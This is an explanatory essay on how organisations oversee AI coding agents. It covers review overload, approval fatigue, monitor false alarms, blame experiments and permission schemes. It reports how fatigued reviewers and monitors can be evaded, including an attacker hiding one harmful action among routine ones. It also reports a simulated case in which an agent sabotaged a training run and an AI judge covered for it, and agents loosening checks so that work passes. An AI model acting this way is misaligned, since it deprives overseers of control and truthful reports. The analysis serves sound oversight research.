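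If the load grows by 30 percent a year, doubling capacity once delays overload by only $\ln 2/\ln 1.3\approx 2.6$ years. But if better tools increase capacity by a steady percentage each year, they can keep up indefinitely unless the load grows faster. Naito does not calibrate his theory on real institutions, and he designed it for those that must accept work from anyone. Japan's patent office, for example, received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. A company can decide how many changes its own agents produce, so it is never forced into overload this way.

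The stronger reply to Monperrus is that an AI reviewer cannot bear the consequences of approving a change, though it may understand the change better than the engineer does. The engineer can bear those consequences but still doesn't understand the change. In Naito's view, a person who relies on an AI verifier that nobody has verified is certifying work that nobody has reviewed. That is a good reason to test the AI reviewer, but it doesn't mean someone has to repeat every check. If the shop knows from tests how often the reviewer misses faults, the head of the product can understand and answer for the decision to rely on it, even though nobody answers for the 75 approvals individually.

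Romanchuk and Bondar's argument is therefore most convincing as a warning about a particular way of organising work. Managers can change four of its five conditions, and Romanchuk and Bondar offer three alternatives: producing less, giving someone ownership of whole batches, or openly accepting that the system acts on its own.

### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed field evidence comes from a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI within twelve months. Output was measured as merged pull requests per engineer, where a pull request is a proposed code change and merging adds it to the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

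The company reached its goal in the tenth month. By then, it had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
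| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

These figures fit quite well with the idea that people can check only so much work. By a rough calculation, the number of pull requests with a written human comment grew by about two-thirds ($0.21\times3.1/0.39\approx1.7$), not much more than the number of reviewers did, while the number without one grew about fourfold ($0.79\times3.1/0.61\approx4$). The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but their silent approvals roughly doubled. A reviewer can read a pull request carefully and approve it without comment, so a silent approval isn't proof that the work went unchecked.

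The company also avoided part of the problem by dropping Romanchuk and Bondar's second condition. By the end of the study, almost a third of pull requests had no human review, and for some changes the company had begun to replace it with AI review and automatic approval. If one of those changes caused a failure, there would be no overloaded approver to blame, and the investigation would have to start with whoever decided that such changes needed no human approval.

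There was little sign that quality fell. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell slightly, from 91 to 85 percent. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, went down a little. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code. If the lost human reviews had been catching many serious faults, some of these figures would probably have got worse.

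He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out slower damage. Merge rates mean less once review has become more lenient, and reverts can be harder to notice as the number of pull requests grows. Neither measure captures undiscovered defects, service incidents or code that has become harder to maintain. The shop's late-payment fault, for example, might not lead to a revert for months. The company was also unusually well placed, with unlimited AI budgets and many new code repositories.

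Another explanation is that human review was never very good at finding faults. Monperrus cites studies at Microsoft in which reviewers mostly commented on style and small improvements and seldom found deep errors in logic. If so, a company could do much less human review without many more failures, but fewer of its people would know the code. Romanchuk and Bondar's argument is about this loss of knowledge, so flat revert rates don't refute it.

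Studies across many organisations also suggest that reviewers are paying less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or have AI projects and finds that human comments per thousand lines of code fell for all kinds of changes, including those with no sign of AI use. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61 percent of agents' pull requests in popular open-source projects had no recorded review, though maintainers may read a change without leaving a comment.

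The evidence is mixed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments than people's, yet developers merged them faster. Some of those comments may come from other agents, which wrote 72 percent of the review comments on agents' pull requests in the popular projects. At He and colleagues' company, AI-written changes drew about 9 percent more human comments than comparable changes and took about 20 percent longer from first review to merge.

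### How people tire of approving

So far, $H$ has depended mainly on time, but it can also fall during the day as people tire of answering requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this "approval fatigue" as users no longer paying close attention to what they approve.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove fatigue. The website Hyrax reports that in a test by Anthropic, people caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. They blocked about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

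Fatigue seems to explain the drop, but it can be only part of the problem, because even fresh reviewers missed about five in six. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes, perhaps because people read a plan but click through single commands. They may also reject a harmless plan because they would prefer another approach. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that approval requests in commercial products mostly show the raw command on one line, which gives the reviewer very little information for a decision.

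In Anthropic's test, an automated classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands, and its performance did not decline during a session. Anthropic sells this product and used the results to justify making it the default. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a university test with deliberately ambiguous requests, in which the automated approver missed 81 percent of the risky actions.

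*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that people may keep approving an agent's work out of habit or pressure to deliver, rather than because they trust it more. A company that mistakes these approvals for growing trust might give the agent more freedom without good reason.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who supervise an agent also gradually lose the skills they need to notice its mistakes, because they do less of the work themselves. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983. A better machine gives its operator less practice, which leaves the operator less prepared for the rare case in which it fails. Mitchell and colleagues add that if developers treat approvals as a sign of success in training, agents could learn from tired reviewers to write confident summaries that are easy to approve.

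They accept that better tools would help but doubt that tools are enough, because an explanation is useful only to someone who still has the skill and attention to judge it. Theirs is a position paper and reports no experiment. Some of their evidence for lasting loss of skill comes from developers' own accounts and from research on other tasks, such as a brain-activity study of people writing essays, so the size of the effect on people who supervise agents is unknown. But if they are right, $H$ falls over the same years that $G$ rises.

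### How often an agent should ask

Asking a person about every action may be less safe than asking about fewer if the person's attention runs out. Turan (2026) explores this in *Oversight Has a Capacity* with a "guard", a program that scores the risk of each proposed action and either allows it or asks a person. The work combines measurement and simulation.

Turan wrote and labelled 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as deleting a folder or deploying code, many of them deliberately difficult. A guard used rules and a language model to score the actions. The scores separated safe from dangerous actions poorly, and the guard could catch every dangerous action only by asking a person about nearly all the actions. Turan also had a language model label the actions while playing three kinds of reviewer, from pragmatic to cautious. Their agreement was moderate (Fleiss' kappa of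 0.52, where 1 is perfect), which suggests that the correct labels are themselves open to dispute.

The reviewer's fatigue is simulated. Turan assumes that a reviewer who has already handled $\ell$ requests catches a dangerous action with probability:

$$r(\ell)=\max\big(0.2,\;1-0.02\max(0,\,\ell-C)\big)$$

Here $C$ is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring. With $C=25$, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests, half of them after 50 requests, and a fifth after 65. Turan then varied how often the guard asked the reviewer and counted how many dangerous actions went ahead because either the guard or the tired reviewer allowed them.

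| Requests before the reviewer tires | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions that go ahead at that share | Dangerous actions that go ahead if the guard asks about all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, asking about everything is worse than asking about roughly two-thirds. Turan says this follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about real people. Judging by Anthropic's test, the curve also overestimates how well fresh reviewers perform, and it includes no recovery after a break. The exact percentages mean little for a company, because two-thirds of Turan's actions were dangerous, while almost everything a working agent does is harmless. Avoiding needless questions is still sensible, because each one uses up attention that the reviewer may need later for a dangerous action.

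An attacker could exploit reviewer fatigue by hiding one harmful action among many routine ones. In Turan's simulation with $C=25$, a guard that refers 88 percent of routine actions to the reviewer lets the harmful one through 40 percent of the time after 50 routine actions. A guard that refers 26 percent keeps the reviewer fresh for about 100 routine actions. Its protection then declines too, so referring fewer actions only increases the number of routine actions the attacker needs.

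### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose the shop's agents take 10,000 harmless actions in a day, and a monitor wrongly flags 1 percent of them. If each of those 100 false alerts takes 20 minutes to check, checking them all takes about 33 hours. An engineer with six hours a day for reviewing would need about five and a half days to get through one day's false alerts.

If a monitor catches all five harmful actions that agents take but also raises 100 false alerts, about 95% of its alerts are false. An engineer who has just dismissed 20 false alerts in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be false. Staff at Knight Capital likewise did not act on 97 emails that could have warned them.

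The monitor's false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.18 percent to produce only the 18 alerts that the engineer can check. If the agents' activity then grew tenfold, the rate would have to fall to 0.018 percent. A monitor that seems very accurate in a test can therefore produce more alerts than people can check once the agents are busy enough.

The shop can instead raise the risk score at which the monitor sends an alert, but then it will probably miss more harmful actions. Whoever chooses that score should know how many alerts the staff can check. If the engineer gets 100 alerts a day and dismisses the one that mattered without checking it properly, an investigation should look first at whoever chose the score and the staffing.

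## Whom people blame when an agent fails

After a failure, colleagues, customers and journalists form opinions about who was at fault, often before any investigation has finished. Their conclusions can differ from those of an investigator who asks who set the staffing, the permissions and the deadline.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when a system of people and automation fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little control over it, while the technology keeps its good reputation. The title compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

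One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Workers fixing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off a flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. Then a relief valve jammed open and water drained away. The backup supply couldn't get through because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators also had to infer the cooling water level from a different tank, which stayed full, so they concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted.

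Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error, meaning the operators' error. The early coverage paid much less attention to the managers, who had known for weeks that the pipe was causing trouble and had kept the reactor running, or to the people who had designed the control room.

Elish doesn't expect this after every accident. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. She suggests two reasons. The story came out nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also had no way to see that the machine was malfunctioning, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island knew something was wrong. An approver is therefore most likely to be blamed soon after a public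 failure, if there was a visible sign of trouble they could have acted on.

The idea of a moral crumple zone combines a claim about who gets blamed with a claim that the blame belongs elsewhere. Surveys and experiments can test the first claim, but the second depends on whether the person blamed had enough control. Porter and colleagues think the nearest operator is often not the most culpable person, but gets blamed because a failure to step in is so easy to see.

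A person can deserve some blame and still be blamed for other people's failures. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in automatic braking was disabled while Uber's software was driving. Police said the safety driver had been streaming a television programme. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) note in *Unsafe at any AUC* that prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, and they treat her as a moral crumple zone. If the police were right, she was careless, but she hadn't chosen to disable the automatic braking.

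### Sharing a mistake with an AI teammate

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 people in total from an online panel. Participants read about a two-member team that processes loan applications at a bank. An internal investigation had found the team responsible for a mistake, but participants did not learn which member had made it. The second member was an AI system for some participants and a human colleague for others. Participants then divided responsibility between the two members on a slider from 0 to 100.

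| Study and sample | Mistake | Person judged | Share with an AI teammate | Share with a human teammate | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302 people) | Discriminatory lending | The participant | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
| 2 (602 people) | Falsified financial information | An employee | 64.6 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
| 2 | Wrong file numbers | An employee | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
| 3 (296 people) | Loans that customers could not afford | The participant | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
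| 4 (601 people) | Discriminatory lending | Someone called Jo | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |
| 4 | Discriminatory lending | The participant | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |

The effect size *d* is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. (For the falsified information, the paper also gives an average of 65.6, but 64.6 fits its other statistics.)

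In every comparison, the person received a larger share of the blame when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person. This held even when participants judged themselves, although people usually try to avoid blame. But in the first study, participants with an AI teammate still gave themselves slightly less than half of the blame.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy. People see an AI as working within limits that others set, so they regard the human as the one who could have decided differently. In the second study, ratings of autonomy statistically accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points of difference. This doesn't prove that perceived autonomy caused the difference, because participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility and may have been justifying their answer. Neither how much of a mind people saw in the AI nor how threatened they felt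 by it explained the effect.

Nyilasy and colleagues consider an even split the rational answer, since nothing in the story indicated which teammate was at fault. This is doubtful when one of the two is software, which cannot deserve blame. A participant who gave the employee 65 points may have thought that a person has to answer for a loan decision, and the employee was the only person on the slider. Participants could not assign blame to the bank that designed the process or the company that sold the AI.

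### Who chose the method

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, at first seem to find the opposite. In their five studies, participants read a story in which somebody loses money because an AI hacks bank accounts, and they learned exactly what the user and the AI each did. They rated each party separately from 0 to 100, so they could blame both heavily or neither. In the second study, about 160 people each read one of three versions of the story.

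| What happened | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI | Effect size (*d_z*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking accounts, and it did | 86.7 | 47.4 | 0.96 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and it chose to hack accounts | 49.7 | 73.7 | 0.48 |
| The AI decided by itself to seek money and power, and hacked accounts | 49.4 | 73.2 | 0.44 |

(Here *d_z* is the average gap between a participant's two ratings, divided by the spread of those gaps.)

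The first version is misuse, and the other two are misalignment, in which an AI pursues a goal or uses a method that its user did not ask for. People mainly blamed whoever had chosen the illegal method. If the AI had chosen it, whether the AI had also chosen the goal made little difference. Judgments of causation followed the same pattern.

In the third study, with 160 new participants, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles. When an AI told a person to make money and the person decided to hack accounts, the person's blame was about 94, compared with 74 for an AI that had done the same. The AI that gave the instruction received 26, about half of what a human user received for an equivalent instruction. People do blame an AI, but they blame a human more for the same act.

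The remaining studies added parties to the story. When participants read that the developer had released the AI without safety tests, they rated the developer as a major cause of the loss. They rated the user as less of a cause than did participants whose story left out the developer, but the two groups rated the AI about the same. Splitting the AI into a language model that plans and a tool that acts had a similar effect. In the version where the AI chose to hack, the user's blame fell from about 50 to 28. An incident report that names five agents might therefore lead readers to blame the engineer less than one that refers to "the system", even if the facts are the same.

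### Why the findings conflict

Several earlier experiments also found that people blamed the machine. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 people each read six stories in which a driver's mistake caused a crash, and blamed automated drivers more than human ones. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, found that people hold a car's warning system partly responsible if it uses AI, even though it only advises the driver, but not if it is purely mechanical. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, reports three studies in which people who saw more of a mind in an AI blamed it more.

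*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) points out that the result depends on what the researchers compare. A driver alone in the car is the obvious person to blame, and people may expect fewer mistakes from a machine. The result changes when a person and a machine share the task, as they do at a human gate.

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, studied how people assign blame for crashes of cars that have a main driver and a backup driver, either of which could be a human or a machine. In some stories, the main driver was steering correctly until the backup swerved into a pedestrian. People blamed the backup, with no significant difference between human and machine backups. In other stories, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the backup failed to step in. Both had made a mistake, and people blamed the human more than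 the machine, by about 17 points in a study with 786 participants and by at least 13 in one with 382.

Participants blamed a machine driver less when its backup was a human (57 on average) than when its backup was another machine (68). They thought the human and machine drivers equally competent, so low expectations of the machine do not explain the difference. The effect disappeared in a third study, in which the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

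Four differences between the scenarios could account for most of the conflict:

- whether people judge the machine alone or together with a human who also made a mistake
- whether they know who made the mistake, which Nyilasy and colleagues left open
- whether the machine chose the harmful method or followed an instruction
- whether participants had to divide a fixed amount of responsibility or could rate each party separately

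The human's job may also matter. The user in Carro and Lagnado's second study had only asked for money, while the backup driver in Awad and colleagues' study was there to catch mistakes. No experiment has varied all of these factors in a single scenario, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

If it is right, people would blame the shop's engineer more than the agent for the late payments. The agent wrote faulty code and the engineer, whose job was to catch such faults, approved it, much like a backup driver who failed to step in. A coding agent that deletes a live database during a routine task is more like Carro and Lagnado's second version, and people would probably blame the agent and its developer more.

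### How responsible the overseer feels

Most of these participants judged somebody else, and the rest only imagined being involved. In *Don't blame me*, 274 people had to act themselves. They watched ten short videos of a delivery drone in trouble, and each time had up to seven seconds to choose one of the available actions or reject them all. A simulated AI ruled out some of the unsafe actions, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the group. In the last round, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated their own responsibility, the AI's and its developer's on a seven-point scale.

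People with one option felt less responsible than everyone else, while people with two options felt as responsible as those with six. By a rough calculation from the published test statistics, the number of options explains about 36 percent of the variation in how people ranked on their own responsibility, and about 4 percent for the AI's responsibility. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between the groups. People with one option therefore felt less responsible without shifting much of the responsibility to the AI or the developer.

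They could still have rejected the only action offered, but participants across all groups did this in fewer than 2 percent of decisions. Rejecting it could not save the drone, so they hardly had a real choice. An approval log records an approval made in this situation like any other decision, so a manager who reads the log may blame an approver who feels there was nothing to decide. The experiment can't show how often this happens, because nobody asked outsiders to judge the same crashes.

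### Where practitioners place responsibility

For *Agentic Business Process Management*, Vu, Klievtsova and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 people who manage or automate business processes. These practitioners saw responsibility for an agent's failure as shared among organisations, developers and business leaders. They thought the organisation that deploys the agent is ultimately responsible and has to oversee critical tasks, while developers have to build reliable systems. Key users and application owners would be the first people to contact when something goes wrong, and some practitioners wanted a dedicated team for this.

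This differs from the moral crumple zone, because the practitioners placed final responsibility on the organisation and not on whoever was closest to the agent. But none of them had practical experience with AI agents of this kind, and only 10 were familiar with the term "agentic AI". They were describing a sensible arrangement in advance, with nobody's job at risk. The sample was also small and came mostly from large multinational companies. The interviews are useful evidence of what practitioners consider fair, but not of what they would do after an expensive failure.

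### From short scenarios to incident reviews

The experiments have a similar limit. Participants read a few sentences, take the facts as given and move a slider. In a real review, the facts are in dispute and the records are incomplete. The people giving evidence may fear for their careers, and lawyers may advise them to say little. Some of the reviewers may have chosen the agent or set the deadline themselves.

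Under these pressures, a company that expects a lawsuit may prefer to blame an employee's mistake rather than its own design, or it may protect the employee because it would have to pay anyway. People can also divide blame and payment differently. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* cites research in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm done by machines but expected developers to pay more.

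Culture may also matter. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* describes the same experiment run in four countries. British participants blamed people more for producing harmful text with a language model than without one, but the summary of results reports no such effect for the United States, China or Singapore.

Elish's cases are real accidents, but she chose them to illustrate an idea, and they mostly show how the press and official reports assigned blame. They do not show how often operators take the blame for other people's failures. In the experiments, ordinary people with no stake in the outcome also tended to blame the human when a person and a machine had both made a mistake. Together, the cases and experiments give reason to expect this bias in incident reviews and to check for it, but they do not measure how large it is inside a company.

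### What an organisation fails to learn

Blaming the approver can be unfair, and *Bad, mad, and cooked* warns that it can cause the person moral injury. It can also stop the organisation from finding out what went wrong. Once reviewers have found someone to blame, they have less reason to ask why the plan omitted late payments or why the approval screen showed only a green tick.

According to Kroll and colleagues, organisations with unusually good safety records investigate failures to improve the system and do not treat blaming individuals as the main remedy, though they still make clear who is accountable for each decision. Nyilasy and colleagues warn that people's readiness to hold the human responsible could distort what a company learns from its failures, and they suggest safe ways for staff to report near misses. An engineer who expects to be blamed for every missed fault has good reason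 not to report the harmless ones, even though the company could learn from those without any harm being done.

This risk is plausible, but none of the experiments measured learning. Three Mile Island shows that blame does not always prevent learning. The presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures, but one of its central recommendations was to design control rooms around the people who use them. The commission had the time and authority to look beyond the operators, which a company's internal review may lack.

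Blaming the AI can end an inquiry just as early. Joo warns that people may use an AI as a scapegoat, and a company can easily accept that "the model made a mistake" because no one loses their job. But the shop would learn as little from this as from blaming the engineer, because reviewers would still have too little time for each change whether the shop replaced the engineer or the model.

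## Ways to match responsibility with control

If the shop replaced the engineer or the model, it would still have 90 changes a day and one person who can properly check 18. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that an organisation in this position has three choices: produce less, make someone responsible for whole batches or systems, or let the system act and treat the results as the organisation's liability.

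| Choice | Who answers for a failure | Main cost | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the agents to the pace of review | The person who approved the change | Most of the speed that agents offer | Managers raise the limit under pressure |
| Give someone a batch or a system | The named owner, for the checks and the accepted rate of faults | A new role, and some faults that nobody looked for | The owner has no power to hold the work |
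| Let the system act | The organisation, and whoever designed the controls | Harm that no person had a chance to prevent | Liability arrives after the harm |

A company can combine these methods. The shop might slow down changes to its payment code, check a sample of the changes to its web pages, and let an agent restart a stalled server on its own.

### Slowing the agents to the pace of review

If the shop limits its agents to 18 changes a day, the engineer can understand each one and can fairly answer for what a competent reviewer would have found. The shop would then give up the other 72 changes a day. It would need five engineers to review all 90 individually.

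Software has to enforce the limit, because people will ignore a request to slow down when they're busy. It could stop giving tasks to the agents whenever the changes waiting for review would take more than six hours to check. Counting hours is safer than counting changes, since one large change can take longer to check than ten small ones. A head of product who raises the limit without adding reviewers answers for what the reviewers then miss.

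Reviewers who have enough time may still not use it. Jarmak recommends "cognitive forcing functions", steps that make a reviewer think before accepting. An engineer might, for example, have to name the most likely fault before the approval screen shows the test results. In a 199-person experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, such steps reduced but didn't eliminate people's acceptance of wrong AI answers. Participants gave the most effective steps the worst ratings, so a company that judges its gates by staff satisfaction may remove the ones that work best.

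Slowing down suits work that can wait, such as code changes. It is much less suitable for an agent that answers customers or responds to a cyberattack, because a delay of several hours can defeat the purpose.

### Owning a batch

A batch owner answers for a group of changes together. Romanchuk and Bondar do not explain how the owner would check the batch, but one obvious method is random sampling, which factories have long used.

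Suppose that a fraction $p$ of the items in a large batch is defective and the owner checks $n$ items at random. If the owner recognises every defect in the sample, the chance of finding at least one is:

$$P(\text{at least one})=1-(1-p)^n$$

If 2 percent of items are defective and the owner checks 50, the probability of finding at least one defect is $1-0.98^{50}\approx0.64$. The owner sees a clean sample the other 36 percent of the time.

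| Items checked at random | Chance of finding a defect if 2% are defective | Highest defect rate that a clean sample leaves plausible | Time at 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 5.8% | 17 hours |
| 90 | 84% | 3.3% | 30 hours |
| 149 | 95% | 2.0% | 50 hours |
| 300 | 99.8% | 1.0% | 100 hours |

The third column uses 95 percent confidence. If 5.8 percent of the batch were defective, a sample of 50 would contain no defects only one time in twenty.

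The shop's agents produce 450 changes in a five-day week. If the owner picks 50 at random, understands each one and finds no faults, the owner can truthfully say so and has good evidence that fewer than about 6 percent of the week's changes are faulty. The owner cannot claim to have approved the other 400 changes individually, or that the batch is free of faults, since about two dozen faulty changes could remain.

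The owner can also claim to have decided in advance how to respond to a defect in the sample. If 2 percent of the 450 changes are faulty, the batch contains nine faults, and a sample of 50 will include one on average. Fixing that one and releasing the rest would leave eight. A sensible rule might be to hold the whole batch after any fault that affects payments and to take a larger sample after a minor one.

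Random sampling is poor at finding a single serious fault. If only one of the week's 450 changes mishandles late payments, a sample of 50 has an 11 percent chance of including it. The owner should check every change to the payment code and sample the rest. The owner can't use changes picked because they look risky to estimate the defect rate among the others, so the two groups need separate records.

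The calculated odds are also too high if reviewers overlook defects. A reviewer who notices only half of them would find at least one in the sample of 50 about 40 percent of the time, rather than 64 percent. The shop can estimate the share of defects its reviewers notice by planting known faults, as it would to test a human gate.

Batch ownership gives the owner a claim they can defend, but the organisation has to create a new role and accept that some faulty changes will reach customers. Many companies already accept this in practice, though few managers will like writing down how many faulty changes they accept. Batch ownership fails if the owner can report a bad sample but can't hold the release. It is also unsuitable for actions that can't be undone, because even if faults are rare on average, a single one could destroy the customer database.

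### Owning a system

A batch owner decides whether a group of changes is good enough to release. A system owner answers for how the system performs afterwards, whichever change caused the trouble. At the shop, the system owner could be responsible for making sure that everyone who pays receives their order or a refund.

The system owner therefore needs to measure results. Comparing payments with orders and refunds every day would reveal the late-payment fault within about a day of it first affecting a customer, even if no reviewer had noticed it in the code. The owner would also need the authority to stop the release, restore the old version and pay refunds.

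This works well for failures that show up quickly and that the shop can repair. It works badly for a slow leak of personal data, because comparing payments would not detect the leak and a refund would not undo it.

### Letting the system act and making the organisation liable

Romanchuk and Bondar's remaining option is to let automated systems deploy changes on their own authority. They concede that this doesn't restore anyone's responsibility for individual decisions. Instead, the organisation formally acknowledges the responsibility vacuum and accepts the consequences as a whole. They also think the legal and governance frameworks this requires are largely undeveloped.

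Whether a company reviews every change may make little difference to customers. Air Canada had to compensate Moffatt although no employee had approved the chatbot's answer, and a company that reviews every change can also owe damages. The choice mainly affects who has to answer inside the organisation. Without that review, it is whoever gave the system its authority.

DeBardeleben argues that liability alone is not enough, because the prospect of paying damages gives a company a reason to be careful but does not stop an agent as it picks a harmful action. In his example, an agent has to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could make the run finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or switching off a diagnostic, but either step could hide evidence that the physics was wrong. Although the laboratory might be liable afterwards, something has to block the change before the agent makes it.

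He therefore wants companies to turn their liability into controls before the agent acts. One component proposes a change, and another, which can see the diagnostic evidence, criticises it. A policy gate holds sensitive actions for further approval. The component that carries out the change can reach only a restricted area, and a monitor watches it run. An auditor later looks for patterns across many actions, such as permissions that keep growing. The agent must not control the means of stopping it, and the system should refuse to act when its authorisation is unclear.

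Separate components are not always independent. DeBardeleben describes simulated tests by Anthropic in which a research agent sabotaged a training run that it opposed, and the AI judge that reviewed the record declined to report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection. He presents his design as a way to reduce risk but reports no measurements of how well it works. Safeguards can also come late. In high-frequency trading, which Romanchuk and Bondar use as a comparison, regulators introduced automatic trading halts, known as circuit breakers, only after failures had happened.

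### Extending permission one class of action at a time

An organisation does not have to grant all this authority at once. Jarmak proposes widening an agent's permissions in steps, separately for each class of action. A company cannot judge from hundreds of successful server restarts whether the same agent can safely replace passwords and access keys, a task that can lock everyone out.

Suppose the shop's agent proposes refunds of less than €50 for late payments, and an employee must approve each one. The shop first defines a correct outcome as the right customer receiving the right amount once. It then records every proposal, including those that employees reject, change or leave unanswered. If it recorded only completed refunds, the agent's worst proposals would be missing from the figures.

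Approval rates can mislead even when the record is complete. If the employee approves every refund but first corrects the amount in one of ten, the approval rate is 100 percent, even though the agent alone would have got a tenth of the refunds wrong. Jarmak therefore wants companies to track approvals without changes, the changes themselves, and what happened afterwards. A rise in both unchanged approvals and reversals would suggest that employees have stopped checking.

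Jarmak cites an article by Bala Priya C that suggests widening an agent's permissions when people approve about 95 percent of its proposals unchanged, but the article reports no measurement to support this figure. The percentage also means little without the number of cases. If employees approved 19 of 20 proposals unchanged, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 75 percent to almost 100 percent.

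Even a perfect record proves less than it seems to. If the shop observes $n$ refunds without a failure, the highest failure rate $p$ that remains plausible at 95 percent confidence satisfies:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05$$

For 300 refunds, this gives $p\approx0.01$, which is roughly $3/n$. So 300 refunds without a mistake show only that the failure rate is probably below about 1 percent. At 1,000 refunds a month, that still allows up to ten mistakes. The shop would need about 3,000 refunds without a mistake to lower the limit to 0.1 percent, and about 30,000 to lower it to 0.01 percent.

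The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent, that the shop notices every failure, and that nothing relevant changes. Jarmak points out that a record applies only to one combination of model, instructions and software. A provider that replaces the model may therefore reset the count to zero.

Ten mistaken refunds a month may be tolerable because each is small and the shop can correct it. The same failure rate would be unacceptable for deleting live databases, and no company will ever have a record of 30,000 safe deletions by which to judge an agent. Jarmak therefore recommends always requiring human approval for irreversible actions and others that could do very widespread damage, however good the agent's record.

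A permanent requirement that people check irreversible acts helps only if there are few enough for them to check. If the agents propose 90 a day, the engineer again has only four minutes for each. The strongest reason to automate small refunds and server restarts is that it leaves people time for the decisions they must still make.

Jarmak would also test an agent's supervisors before its permissions are widened. They should be able to predict what an action will affect, find the evidence for it and explain how to reverse it. Whoever decides to widen the permissions is responsible for that decision and should be able to produce the record that justified it.

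### Replacing a human review with rules or agents

An organisation that lets a system act must also decide whether software can take over the reviews. *The Last Human Gate* tests this on 300 fictional company projects, such as buying software from a supplier or building an application. Each project goes through five or six specialist reviews on subjects such as contracts, security and system design, for a total of 1,700 reviews.

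A program generated the facts and documents for each project. The reviewer also received the facts in structured form, along with the company's policy as executable rules. A review counted as a full success only if the decision, findings, required actions, quoted evidence and record of authority were all correct. Refusing a bad project counted as a success.

Three language models did the reviews. As a control, an ordinary program with no language model applied the same rules to the same facts.

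| Result | Rules program | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek v4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decision in a review | 100% | 100% | 98.1% | 95.2% |
| Full success in a review | 100% | 95.0% | 83.3% | 74.2% |
| Full success in every review of a project | 100% | 76.9% | 42.3% | 24.7% |
| Approvals that should have been refusals or holds | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Critical problems missed | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
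| Projects fully successful in three repeat runs | Not repeated | 9 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

Most of the models' failures were only in the evidence they quoted. In one, Gemini correctly blocked a project but quoted two fields in the opposite order from the source. With such differences allowed, Gemini succeeded on 95 percent of whole projects, while the other two models stayed below 50 percent. The two wrong approvals were more serious. Luna approved a project that lacked a required data-protection agreement, and DeepSeek submitted a placeholder approval when it ran out of turns.

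The rules program's perfect score is unsurprising because the same policy defined the right answers. Still, it shows that a company may not need a language model to apply a policy once someone has put the facts and the policy into a clean form. The experiment did not test whether agents can extract facts from untidy documents, which is usually the difficult part. It also included no human reviewers, so it cannot show whether the models did better or worse than the people they might replace.

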